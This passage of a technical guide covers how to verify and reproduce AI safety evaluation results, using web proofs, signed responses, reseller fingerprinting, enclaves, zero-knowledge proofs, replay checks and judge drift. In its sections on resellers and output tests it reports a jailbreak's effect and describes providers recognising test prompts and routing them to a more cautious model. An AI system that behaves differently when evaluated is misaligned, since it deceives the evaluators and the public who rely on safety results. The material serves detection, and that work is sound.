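This design makes it much harder, but not impossible, to fake the order of events. A dishonest researcher could collect responses in both formats first, write a plan to suit them, and keep whichever responses matched the random bits. In this study, that would have taken at most 640 calls instead of 320. A safety evaluator could make this harder by using the random numbers to pick 500 requests from a collection of 50,000. Someone who wanted to see the responses before writing the plan would then have to collect them for nearly all 50,000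 requests.

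## Can a recorded response be proved to come from the named provider or model?

An evaluator could type 500 made-up responses into a file, get a timestamp for its checksum and publish an artifact that passes every check described so far. To rule this out in the invented example, a reviewer needs evidence that Google's servers sent the text and that gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 produced it. Evidence that Google sent the text doesn't show which model produced it, because a provider can send a response from a different model than the one it names.

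### Why a saved HTTPS session isn't proof

Harnesses reach hosted models over HTTPS, which protects the traffic with a protocol called TLS. When a connection opens, the server proves its identity with a certificate, and the two sides agree on secret session keys. An evaluator could save the encrypted traffic along with these keys, but this would not prove to others that the responses came from the provider, because the evaluator could use the same keys to forge them.

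A recorded TLS connection doesn't prove to a reviewer that a response came from the provider's server, because both sides of the connection have the same keys. Each encrypted message carries a tag that only someone with those keys could have computed. The evaluator can therefore tell that the response came from the server, but a reviewer can't rule out that the evaluator wrote a different response, encrypted it and computed a valid tag. The server's signature covers only the setup of the connection. Kalka and Kirejczyk (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* that the server doesn't have to sign the data it sends, so the client can't prove to a third party where the data came from.

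### Web proofs

A web proof solves this by giving part of the client's key to a second party, the notary. In TLSNotary, the protocol that Kalka and Kirejczyk review, it works like this:

1. **The evaluator and the notary open the connection together.** Normally, the client picks a secret number *c* and the server a secret number *s*. They exchange *cG* and *sG*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, and both can then compute the shared secret *csG*. In TLSNotary, the notary also picks a number, *n*, and the server receives (*c* + *n*)*G*. The shared secret becomes *csG* + *nsG*. The evaluator can compute only *csG* and the notary only *nsG*.
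2. **They exchange messages with the server.** They use secure multi-party computation, which lets two parties calculate a result from their secret inputs without revealing them to each other. The server sees an ordinary connection. The evaluator can read the response, but the notary can't.
3. **The notary signs a commitment to the transcript.** This is a short value that fixes the contents without revealing them.
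4. **The evaluator chooses what to disclose.** They can publish the request and response but hide the access key that pays for their calls.
5. **The reviewer checks the result.** They verify the notary's signature, the disclosed text and the identity of the server.

The evaluator can't forge a response alone, because computing a valid tag takes both parts of the key.

In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) measured how much time notarization adds. A direct call to ministral-8B, a model hosted by Mistral, took 0.90 seconds, and a notarized call took 2.93 seconds. For 500 requests sent one after another, the extra 2.03 seconds per call would add about 17 minutes. Preparing the next connection while the current request was running cut the time for the first message to 1.59 seconds. But the 32nd message in a conversation took 6.03 seconds, because every request repeats the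 conversation so far.

The delay depends on the amount of text rather than the size of the model. These tests used 500-byte requests and 1 KB responses, so a safety evaluation with longer responses would be slower. The public notary that Grigor and colleagues used limited each session to 4 KB of uploads and 16 KB of downloads, which is too little for many tests of agents.

The reviewer has to trust the notary, which could help the evaluator forge a transcript. Grigor and colleagues ran some of their notaries themselves. That is fine for measuring speed, but an evaluator who did the same would hold both parts of the key. Grigor and colleagues suggest using an independent organisation, splitting the notary's role among several parties or running the notary on trusted hardware. Using trusted hardware made a 32-message session about 12% slower.

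A web proof covers everything the evaluator discloses from the response, including the served-model string. After Google's redirect in May 2025, a developer could have used one to show outsiders that Google's server had returned the 05-06 name in response to a request for 03-25. It would not have shown which model was running, because Grigor and colleagues assume that the provider behaves correctly. Their system also can't stop someone from reusing old proofs or choosing which outputs to reveal, so, like a checksum, it doesn't expose unreported runs.

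### Responses signed by the provider

Providers could make notaries unnecessary by signing their responses. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes adding signatures to existing APIs without changing the rest of the request or response. The client adds a field asking for an attestation, preferably with a random number to make replays easier to detect. The provider hashes the canonical forms of the request and the response, signs the two hashes together and returns the signature. A reviewer can recompute both hashes from the call record and check the signature with the provider's public key.

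Many APIs send long responses in pieces. AEX links the pieces in a hash chain that ends with a signed value, so a reviewer can detect whether any are missing or reordered.

If an intermediary such as a routing service rewrites a request or response, it too can add a signed receipt that links the hash of the version it received to the hash of the version it passed on. The reviewer then knows who made the change but can't necessarily see the original text.

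Guan lists several things that AEX doesn't prove:

- that the response is true
- that the provider used no hidden prompts, retrieval systems or policy filters
- which weights or hardware produced the response
- that the client can see every intermediate version of a response
- that an intermediary's changes were correct or reasonable

If the provider is dishonest, its signature proves only that it signed the response. Song (2026) makes this objection in *FlashProve-Next*, calling a signed receipt "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". But a reviewer of a safety evaluation may be more worried that the evaluator invented or edited responses, and a provider's signature would rule that out.

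AEX is still a prototype that Guan tested in a local simulation, and providers would have to adopt it. Reviewers would also need the provider's public key long after the evaluation. Guan recommends keeping old keys available until the signatures made with them expire, but a critic might want to check a result eighteen months later. Evaluators should save a copy of the key in a public archive when they run the evaluation.

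### Resellers that may serve a different model

Some evaluators don't reach models through the developer. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they get it. These services attract customers by charging less and serving regions where the official services aren't available. Zhang and colleagues found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

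Researchers tested eight models through each of three services, for 24 endpoints. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends an endpoint a set of chosen questions and compares the responses with those of known models. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match wasn't the advertised model. On two services, the responses sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model.

Zhang and colleagues also tested LLMmap on endpoints they had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged 3% of the endpoints that served the advertised model and missed 5% of the substitutions. If all 24 endpoints had served the advertised model, a 3% error rate would have produced fewer than one false alarm on average, so the 11 mismatches are very unlikely to all be false alarms. Some may still be, because these error rates come from only three of the eight models. In four of the 11 cases, the match was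 a larger or newer relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, and a reseller would rarely save money that way. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know the sellers' intentions, and they treat a fingerprint match as supporting evidence rather than proof.

The choice of service also affected safety results. Under a jailbreak called FlipAttack, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google's API but about 0.67 through the three resellers. An evaluator who used a reseller would have judged Google's model safer than it was. Under a different attack on GPT-5-mini, one reseller's score was twice the official one, although both were tiny (0.04 and 0.02).

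The Gemini result is especially hard to interpret because LLMmap identified the named model at all three resellers. The resellers may have used different settings or hidden instructions, or LLMmap may have been wrong. Either way, an evaluator who checked only the fingerprint would have found no problem.

### Substitutions that output tests miss

Fingerprinting is harder when a provider tries to avoid detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined several ways a provider could avoid it.

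A provider could replace a model with a compressed version that is cheaper to run. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell four models from their compressed versions. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, about the same as guessing. Earlier researchers had used the same kind of classifier to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, so the method can detect the substitution of a different model but not of a compressed version.

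A provider could also replace only some of the responses. Cai and colleagues tried a statistical test of whether two sets of responses come from the same distribution. When a compressed model supplied 20% of the responses, the test did no better than chance. At that rate, 100 of the 500 responses in the invented example could come from the compressed version without the test reliably detecting them. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), a later study of 16 models, also tries to estimate the share of calls that a reseller has sent to another model. It tests these estimates on deliberately mixed endpoints, whose true share is known.

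The most worrying tactic for safety evaluators is for a provider to recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Published sets of harmful requests are easy to recognise, so a provider could also route them to a more cautious model.

Asking the model for its name doesn't help much, because a system prompt that identifies it as LLaMA will often change its answer. Log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to generate each token, provide stronger evidence. But Anthropic's API didn't return them when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025, and other providers can stop returning them.

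Output tests also need reference responses from the genuine model. An evaluator can check a reseller against the official API, but for a closed model there is usually nothing independent to check the official API against. The evaluator can compare the API's current responses with its earlier ones, but Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a provider could tune a changed system to match the old one on the prompts testers are likely to use.

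### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area with encrypted memory that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The hardware can also sign a statement of which software it loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to run evaluations in which the provider keeps its weights secret and the auditor keeps the test secret:

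1. The enclave loads a publicly known software image and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement covering both.
2. The provider checks the statement, then encrypts and uploads the weights. The auditor does the same with the test code and prompts.
3. The enclave computes hashes of the weights, code and prompts, and runs the test.
4. It publishes the overall result in a public log, with a signed statement linking the result to the three hashes.
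5. The provider later serves the model from another enclave, which stops if the weights' hash doesn't match the audited one. Users get a signed statement with each response.

Without the last step, the public would know that some set of weights passed the test, but not whether the same weights were used to answer the public's requests.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The prototype's enclave generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed copy on an ordinary GPU. If the 500 responses in the invented example averaged 300 tokens, generating them would take almost 23 hours in the enclave and about 12 minutes on the GPU.

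The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU $0.12, a ratio of about 48. Schnabl and colleagues also give a ratio of 21.7, which compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU, and they expect the overhead to fall to about five times with GPUs that support enclaves. Grigor and colleagues estimate a lower overhead, 1 to 1.3 times, for models run locally on trusted hardware.

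The rates of toxic responses were similar, at 2.4% in the enclave and 2.6% on the GPU. Accuracy on general knowledge questions was lower in the enclave, at 51.4% compared with 58.9% on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues attribute this gap to the compression and a difference in context size.

Reviewers have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, in this case Amazon, and researchers have found attacks on several kinds of enclave. Repeating the audit on hardware from different companies would let reviewers choose which to trust, but then a single broken enclave could leak the weights or the prompts. The enclave also releases only the overall result, so in the invented example a reader would get an authenticated 12.0% but no responses to re-score with a stricter judge.

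### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs or asking anyone to trust a chip. The provider first publishes a commitment that fixes the model's weights without revealing them, then sends a proof with each response. In the setting that *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes, the reviewer knows the model's architecture, the request, the response and the commitment. The proof passes only if some set of weights matches the commitment and makes that architecture produce that response from that request.

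A provider's commitment to a set of weights doesn't show that they belong to the model it advertises. *Hollow-LLM Attack* describes an extreme case in which a provider commits to weights that take hardly any work to run. But if proofs from April and May use the same commitment, the same weights produced both responses, which a dated snapshot name can't guarantee.

Language models consist of many layers, each processing the output of the one before. *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof for each layer, and the reviewer checks that the committed output of one layer is the committed input of the next.

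A proof can take much longer to make than to check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388.3 seconds to make a proof for Llama-2-7B and 2.36 seconds to check it. At that rate, proofs for 500 responses would take about 54 hours. The paper's own method checks only a sample of the calculation. It takes a few milliseconds to prepare a proof and 12.44 milliseconds to check one, but the proof reveals some of the model's weights, which the owner of a closed model may want to keep secret.

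Another problem, Song points out, is that most of these systems prove the output of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while providers' servers use rounded decimals. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the two versions can produce different ones, and an honest provider then can't prove the response it sent.

FlashProve-Next, Song's own system, allows for rounding errors and checks a random sample of the work. If a share *σ* of the work is wrong, the chance that *k* random checks all miss it is (1 − *σ*)*ᵏ*. With half the work wrong and 105 checks, that chance is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have at most a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of passing undetected.

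At the default setting, however, a provider can get almost half the work wrong, or substitute almost half the tokens, and still pass. Catching errors in a tenth of the work takes 691 checks instead of 105, and proofs then need about 6.6 times as much computation. Even with fewer checks than the default, a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, took 450.2 seconds of GPU time.

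Evaluators can't add zero-knowledge proofs or hardware attestation on their own, because both require the provider to change how it runs the model or do extra work for each response. A web proof is the only method here that authenticates the sender without the provider's cooperation.

| Method | Who sent it? | Which model produced it? | Has anyone altered it since? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved HTTPS session | No proof | No proof | No proof |
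| Checksum with an outside timestamp | No proof | No proof | Detects changes after the timestamp |
| Web proof | The provider's server, if the notary is honest | Only the provider's statement | Detects changes after the session |
| Signed response | The provider or intermediary that signed it | Only the signer's statement | Detects changes after signing |
| Output test | No proof | Evidence that deliberate evasion can defeat | No proof |
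| Trusted hardware | An enclave, which the provider must confirm as its own | The weights with the published hash, if the hardware is sound | Detects changes to whatever the enclave signed |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Someone with the committed weights | The committed weights, within the proof's tolerance | Detects changes to the request or response |

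## How can a reviewer check a headline number without calling the model?

A reviewer can check whether the 500 saved responses in the invented example give the headline figure of 12.0% by replay on an ordinary laptop, even if the provider has since retired the model. But without a web proof or a signature from the provider, the reviewer has to trust that the responses came from Google.

### Replaying the 500 requests

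1. **Verify the manifest.** The reviewer checks the manifest against the hash in the published report and every file against the manifest. Everything matches, so these are the files the evaluator sealed.
2. **Count the records.** The prompt file has 500 request IDs, and each should appear exactly once among the responses and once among the verdicts. Comparing totals isn't enough, because a file with one missing response and one duplicate also has 500 records.
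3. **Check the model names and dates.** All 500 responses have the served-model string gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25. The calls ran from 09:12 to 11:47 UTC on 28 April 2025, eight days before Google redirected that name. The reviewer checks the 500 calls to the judge in the same way.
4. **Parse the raw responses again.** The reviewer extracts the text from each raw response and checks that it is complete and that the harness sent the same text to the judge. The reviewer then extracts a label from each of the judge's raw replies. This needs some care. A script that only searches for the word "harmful" would also count every "not harmful" reply.
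5. **Apply the stored verdicts.** The reviewer matches each label to its request by ID and applies the evaluator's exclusion rules. This gives 60 harmful responses, 440 harmless ones and no exclusions.
6. **Recompute the number.** 60/500 is 0.12.
7. **Compare it with the printed one.** The report gives 12.0%, which matches. The reviewer checks every place where the figure appears, since an abstract can easily keep a value from an earlier draft.

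A short script can do most of the counting and arithmetic:

```python
import json

def load(name):
    with open(name, encoding="utf-8") as f:
        return [json.loads(line) for line in f]

expected = {r["prompt_id"] for r in load("prompts.jsonl")}
verdicts = load("verdicts.jsonl")
labels = {v["prompt_id"]: parse_label(v["raw_response"]) for v in verdicts}

assert len(expected) == len(verdicts) == 500
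assert set(labels) == expected

harmful = sum(label == "harmful" for label in labels.values())
print(f"{harmful}/{len(expected)} = {harmful / len(expected):.1%}")
```

Here `parse_label` is the rule that turns the judge's reply into a label, and the script prints `60/500 = 12.0%`. The reviewer should also run the evaluator's own script. If the two scripts give different results, one of them has a bug or the report describes the method wrongly. Running only the evaluator's script would repeat any mistake in it.

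### Twenty failed calls

Suppose that 20 of the 500 requests timed out on every attempt, so the evaluator has 480 responses, 60 of them harmful. The reviewer can see the gap from the count in step 2. The harmful rate is 60/480, or 12.5%, if the evaluator drops the failed calls, and 60/500, or 12.0%, if the evaluator counts them as harmless.

When evaluating the service as a whole, it is fair to count a response as harmless if a filter blocked it, but a timeout gives no evidence of what the model would have written. The rate for the full set would be 12.0% if all 20 responses had been harmless and 16.0% (80/500) if all had been harmful. The 12.5% figure is a good estimate only if the failures were unrelated to the requests.

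The saved attempts help a reviewer work out why requests failed. Twenty failures within four minutes suggest an outage, whereas twenty failures spread over the whole run, but all on requests about poisons, suggest something that reacts to the content.

A reader can sometimes spot dropped calls from the report alone. With 500 requests, each counted response adds 0.2 percentage points to the rate, so the rate can be 12.4% or 12.6% but not 12.5%. If a report lists 500 requests and a rate of 12.5%, the rate must have been calculated from a different total.

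### One command for a whole paper

Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of check for every number in their paper, *CAUSALVERIFY*, which describes a benchmark of how well language models estimate causes and effects from data. In one part of the benchmark, seven models each wrote statistical code for 100 scenarios. Of the 700 scripts, 426 ran without an error, but 66 of those (15.5%) failed to give an acceptable estimate.

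A reviewer can check the paper's numbers without calling a model by running one command included in the release. The command first verifies the SHA-256 checksum of every pinned input. It then recomputes each number printed in the paper from the lowest-level files released, such as the score for each scenario and model, and compares it with the printed value. Any difference makes the command fail. The confidence intervals come from random resampling, so the release includes the seeds needed to reproduce them.

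In a separate check, Zhang and colleagues reran all 700 saved scripts in a fresh copy of the project. Each script ran or failed as it had before, and 425 of the 426 working scripts gave the same estimate. The exception used random numbers without a seed, and its estimate moved by 1.3%, too little to change the verdict.

The paper also lists what does not re-run:

- **The models' responses.** The release stores them because the endpoints are provider aliases and wouldn't return the same text. At least one of the names, claude-sonnet-4-20250514, is actually a dated snapshot, but its wording would probably vary too.
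- **Three counts from an internal audit.** Only a frozen summary of them survives, because nobody archived the worksheet behind it.
- **The hidden true values for some tasks.** The release withholds them on purpose, and no reported number depends on them.

The paper reports 97.6% agreement when agents re-checked a fifth of 614 verdicts. A fifth is about 123, and the summary records 3 disagreements, so the agreement rate is 120/123, or 97.6%. Because the worksheet is missing, a reader can confirm the division but not the number of disagreements, which is a small but real limitation.

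The release's logs also lack timestamps for one set of 608 calls, so the paper gives the dates on which the researchers archived the results. A reviewer can't tell from these exactly when the models answered.

### Problems in a radiology benchmark

Rerunning the benchmark's own code would have missed most of the faults reported in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (Kozłowski, 2026). Kozłowski had tested five models that write chest X-ray reports, using 30 imaging studies and two prompts, for 300 calls in total. After finding discrepancies while correcting the manuscript, he audited the project as it stood on 27 July 2026 without calling any model.

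| Intended or reported | What the files showed | Check that exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| 300 reports | 297 reports with text, two empty files and one missing file | Comparing the planned calls with the files and their sizes |
| Claude tested with prompts A and B | All 60 Claude calls used prompt C | Tracing the prompt through the code to the request |
| Frontal X-rays in normal greyscale | One side view and four images with no recorded view, which the models received with black and white reversed | Reading the image headers and the conversion code |
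| 30 independent cases | 30 imaging studies from 28 patients | Counting patients separately from studies |
| The same findings compared across models | Different findings compared after the first gap | Matching the labels by case and finding |
| Corrected results in the public archive | Old model names and results | Opening the archive itself |

The log listed the two empty files as "ok", so counting successful calls gave 299 instead of 297. The prompt mistake was harder to see. The program had copied prompt C into the part that called Claude, and a later instruction changed the original but not the copy. The filenames and results were still labelled A and B. Kozłowski inferred this from the code because the project hadn't kept the request bodies. If it had, a reviewer would have found the same prompt text in both conditions within minutes.

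The mismatched findings came from a common shortcut. Each combination of model and prompt had up to 420 labels, 14 for each of the 30 studies. The analysis deleted missing labels separately for each combination, then cut every list to the length of the shortest, 383. If one list lacks its label for finding 2, its label for finding 3 moves up and gets compared with the other lists' labels for finding 2, and the mismatch can continue to the end. The error is easy to miss because all the lists have the same length.

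Kozłowski instead kept the 369 findings that had a label in all ten lists and matched them by case and finding. The main test statistic, which measures how much the ten combinations differ, rose from 154.73 to 182.29. After correction for multiple testing, the number of significantly different pairs rose from 18 to 20 out of 45. Someone who ran the original code would presumably have got 154.73 and reported a successful reproduction.

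The corrected statistic still can't support the original conclusions. Two of its ten columns have the wrong prompt names, and nobody had checked the automatic labels against human readers. Kozłowski therefore withdrew the claims about performance and prompts. Recalculating the statistic can fix a bad match between saved labels, but it can't supply the responses that prompts A and B would have produced.

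Kozłowski acknowledges that he audited his own project and that no independent team has repeated the work. Outsiders can run his checks on synthetic records, but they can't regenerate the 20 out of 45 figure from the public files because the patient data are restricted.

### Missing files and broken code

Reviewers often don't get far enough to find such mistakes. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* examined 85 papers from two software-engineering conferences held in 2024. Of the 69 that used OpenAI models, 18 came with code and data that looked complete, but only five of those were complete enough to run. The researchers partly reproduced two of the five and failed to reproduce the other three.

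One paper reported that GPT-4 and other models could translate code between programming languages, with a success rate of 79.9% for one set of translations from Python. In fifteen new runs, the 95% range was 45.6% to 55.3%. The paper hadn't said which version of GPT-4 it used, so the researchers who reran the test chose gpt-4-0613. Because these were new runs on a live model, the gap doesn't show that the original calculation was wrong. It could also come from the model or the software. Replaying saved responses would test the calculation separately.

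Replay would also avoid the problem of retired models, which affected five of the 18 papers, but most of the other obstacles would remain. Six papers had missing files, six had problems with software library versions, and five had code errors, such as file paths that worked only on the original computer. Of all 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to use.

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* found that eight of the 16 papers with a conference badge for reusable artifacts no longer met the badge's requirements a year later. (The paper's counts by conference, 11 and 4, add up to 15 rather than 16, but the share is about half either way.) Evaluators can prevent many of these failures by asking a colleague to download the artifact and replay it on a different computer before release.

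### What totals leave out

An evaluator who saves only the totals makes some checks impossible. Suppose the artifact for the invented example says that the first judge labelled 60 of the 500 responses harmful and a second judge labelled 75. These totals fit two very different situations:

| | Both judges | First judge only | Second judge only | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second judge is stricter | 60 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
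| The judges flag different responses | 0 | 60 | 75 | 135 |

In the first row, the second judge flags the same 60 responses as the first, plus 15 more. In the second row, the judges have no flagged responses in common, which would make both percentages hard to trust. McNemar's exact test uses only the disagreements to test whether one judge flags more responses than the other. It gives a p-value of about 0.00006 for the first row and 0.23 for the second. A reviewer who has only the totals, 60 and 75, can't tell which row is right and so can't calculate the p-value.

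Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) had this problem with real data in *The Moving Target*. They measured how much scores on trust benchmarks, covering truthfulness, fairness and safety, change between successive versions of four families of open models. They ran about 36,000 individual evaluations across twelve models, five benchmarks and three prompt formats, but saved only the counts for each of the 180 combinations.

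The average change between neighbouring versions was 8.00 percentage points. To judge whether that is large, Fan and colleagues simulated the average they would expect if nothing had changed between versions and got 2.22 points, so the observed change was 3.6 times as large. The simulation treated every score as independent, although the models had answered the same questions. Reusing questions makes differences between versions less noisy, but using the same model with several prompt formats makes them noisier. The researchers couldn't tell which effect was stronger without the individual answers, so they didn't present the comparison as a significance test.

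The counts allow some checks. For example, dividing by all the questions, instead of only those with a readable answer, raises the average change from 8.00 to 8.93 points. But a reviewer can't use the counts to find out which questions changed, or to test how much the result depends on the choice of 200 questions per benchmark.

Storing one character per answer to mark it right or wrong would have taken about 36 kilobytes. The researchers have since changed their software to save individual answers. Because the models are open, someone could rerun them to recover much of the missing detail. This may be impossible with a hosted model.

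### A number that changes without new data

A headline number that a reviewer reproduces exactly from complete records can still be wrong because of the analysis. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had to correct its well-known 50% time horizon for this reason. The measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), fixing one modelling mistake lowered the results for recent models by up to 20% and changed those for earlier models less.

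The mistake involved regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. A common form is

*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* log₂ *t*))),

where *t* is the task's length in minutes and *a* and *b* are numbers estimated from the results. The chance of success is 50% when *t* = 2^(*a*/*b*), so this value is the time horizon. A penalty on *b* makes the curve flatter, which can move the 50% point a long way.

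In an invented case, a strong model has *a* = 5.4 and *b* = 0.600, so its horizon is 2⁹, or 512, minutes. If removing the penalty raises *b* to 0.622 and *a* stays the same, the horizon falls about 20%, to 411 minutes. For a weaker model with *a* = 1.2, the same change in *b* lowers the horizon about 5%, from 4.0 to 3.8 minutes. METR's correction may not have worked exactly this way, but the example shows why a mistake in the curve can matter much more for recent models.

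Rerunning the uncorrected analysis would have produced the same uncorrected horizons. That could have confirmed that METR had done the calculation it said it had, but someone had to question the model behind the calculation to find the mistake. Outsiders can do that too, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and the raw data.

Readers also need to know which version of the analysis a figure comes from. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks two months before the post about the correction. A horizon that changed in January could therefore reflect new evidence, whereas the later regularization fix changed the estimates without any new task results.

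### Faults that replay can't catch

Invented responses replay as exactly as real ones. Kozłowski explicitly says his checks can't detect deliberate fabrication, since someone who controls both the data and the manifest can change them together. A reviewer who suspects fabrication can ask the provider about a few of the response identifiers, but the provider may not keep such records or agree to share them.

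A reviewer also can't detect **selective runs** if the evaluator publishes only one of them. Suppose each of 500 requests has a 12% chance of a harmful response and the evaluator runs the full set several times. The lowest of three runs will average about 10.8%, and the lowest of ten about 9.8%. The effect is smaller if the model refuses most requests every time and its responses vary on only a few, but the published rate will still tend to be too low.

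If a study's plan is fixed before the first model call, a reviewer knows which runs to expect. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Accepted but Wrong*, a study of how often faulty AI-written code repairs pass a check before release. They froze the design with SHA-256 checksums before calling any model, and kept an exact copy of the text because they had needed to reconstruct an earlier study's plan afterwards. They predicted that at most 10% of one group of faulty programs would pass an improved check, and when 11.4% passed, they reported the prediction as missed.

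A wrong scoring rule gives the same wrong number every time. The 15.5% in CausalVerify was 56.1% under the first scoring method and 33.1% under a later one. Zhang and colleagues had changed, among other things, which estimate counted as correct and how the software found it in each script's output. The scripts stayed the same, so a replay with the matching scoring code could have confirmed any of the three percentages. The paper discloses all three and reports that the models ranked in the same order under the first and last methods.

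The final method can also make mistakes, because it uses a judge model to find the estimate. A person checked 44 cases without seeing the judge's answers, and their verdict on whether the script passed matched the judge's in 39 of them. The release replays the judge's stored answers, so it reproduces any mistakes in them.

A reviewer has to read the responses to look for such mistakes in the invented example. Reading the 60 that the judge marked harmful is manageable, but the judge may also have missed some harmful responses among the other 440. If it missed 24, the rate would be 84/500, or 16.8%. A random sample of 50 from the 440 would contain none of those 24 about 5% of the time.

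## What does it mean when a new run gives a different number?

Suppose the provider in the invented example never redirected the target model's name, and a second team sends the same 500 requests six months after the original run. Every response has the expected served-model string. But the judge's name now points to a newer version, which labels 75 of the new responses harmful, so the second team gets 15.0% instead of the original 12.0%.

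The target model may have become less safe, but that is only one of five possible explanations:

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The original number was wrong | Replay the saved records and see whether they give 60/500 |
| The harness changed | Compare the request bodies, exclusions and parsing rules of the two runs |
| The judge changed | Re-score the frozen outputs with today's judge |
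| Chance | Compare the two runs request by request, and repeat the new run |
| The target model changed, or the provider now serves it differently | Send the endpoint prompts whose earlier responses somebody saved, and compare |

The first three checks don't involve the target model at all, so it makes sense to start with them.

### Could the difference be chance?

The simplest test compares the two rates. If *p* is the rate in both runs combined (135/1,000, or 0.135) and *n* is the number of requests in each run, then

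*z* = (0.150 − 0.120)/√(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.030/0.0216 ≈ 1.39.

The p-value is about 0.17. If nothing had changed, two runs would differ by at least this much about one time in six, so this is weak evidence of a change. It doesn't show that nothing changed either, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +7 percentage points. Each run would need about 2,000 responses to give an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 12% to 15%.

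Many safety tests are small. Beyer and colleagues give the example of an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, where the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. They also cite evaluations that used as few as 40 requests. With so few requests, a second team could easily get a very different number even if everything else stayed the same.

The test above treats the runs as two unrelated samples, although both used the same 500 requests. If the model refuses most of those requests every time, the rate varies less between runs than the test assumes, and a difference of 15 harmful responses is more surprising. McNemar's exact test accounts for this by pairing the two labels for each request. If each request is as likely to get a harmful response as before, labels should change in both directions about equally often.

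| | Harmful at first, then harmless | Harmless at first, then harmful | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many labels changed | 45 | 60 | 0.17 |
| Few labels changed | 5 | 20 | 0.004 |

Both rows fit the totals of 60 and 75, but only the second row is strong evidence of a change. To tell which row applies, the second team needs the label for each request in both runs.

Collecting several responses to each request would make either comparison more precise. Beyer and colleagues recommend this partly because a single response at temperature zero doesn't reflect how people use chatbots, which normally sample their responses at random. The original evaluator has to collect the extra responses during the original run, because a second team can only add responses to its own.

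A small p-value can also come from something that affected one whole run, such as a few hours of unusual server conditions. Facchini saw one model's results shift between two halves of a single day. Spreading the new run over several days makes such a shift less likely to mislead the second team.

### How much of it comes from the judge?

The second team also gives today's judge the original 500 responses. It labels 68 of them harmful, or 13.6%.

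| | Original judge | Today's judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 60 (12.0%) | 68 (13.6%) |
| New responses | Unknown | 75 (15.0%) |

The change of judge accounts for 1.6 of the 3.0 percentage points, because both judges scored the same responses in the top row. The other 1.4 points come from the new responses, because the same judge scored both sets in the right-hand column. If the original evaluator had kept only the 12.0% figure, the second team couldn't have separated the two effects and might have attributed the whole rise to the target model.

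These totals don't show that either part is more than chance. For the new responses, comparing 68 with 75 gives a p-value of about 0.53. For the judge, the p-value again depends on the individual labels. McNemar's test gives 0.008 if today's judge kept all 60 original labels and added 8, but about 0.37 if it removed 26 and added 34. A hosted judge can also give different labels on identical calls, so the team should score the frozen outputs several times to see how much the count of 68 varies.

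The empty cell in the table matters too. If the provider has retired the original judge, nobody can find out how it would have labelled the new responses. Suppose it would have labelled 60 of them harmful. Then there would be no change in the target model as measured by the original judge, but a rise of 1.4 points as measured by today's judge. The split into 1.6 and 1.4 is arithmetically correct, but it applies only if we change the judge first and then the responses.

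In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, a study of language models that review scientific papers, Guo (2026) took the reviews that two versions of Claude Opus had written of the same 22 papers and removed the scores. Each version then rated every review with the paper in view, which covered all four combinations of reviewer and rater. When Opus 4.6 did the rating, replacing the older reviews with the newer ones lowered the share of papers on the accept side by 50 percentage points. When Opus 5.5 did the rating, the same replacement lowered it by 23 points, so the size of the effect attributed to the text depended heavily on which version rated it.

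### Evidence that judges change

The problem is older than the use of language models as judges. Researchers have long used the Perspective API, a commercial service that scores how toxic a text is, to compare language models. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, gave the service text that it had already scored years or months before. One widely used dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, had 21,744 toxic prompts when its creators released it in 2020. In February 2023, the service rated only 11,676 of its prompts toxic. (That is a fall of 46%, although the paper gives 49%.)

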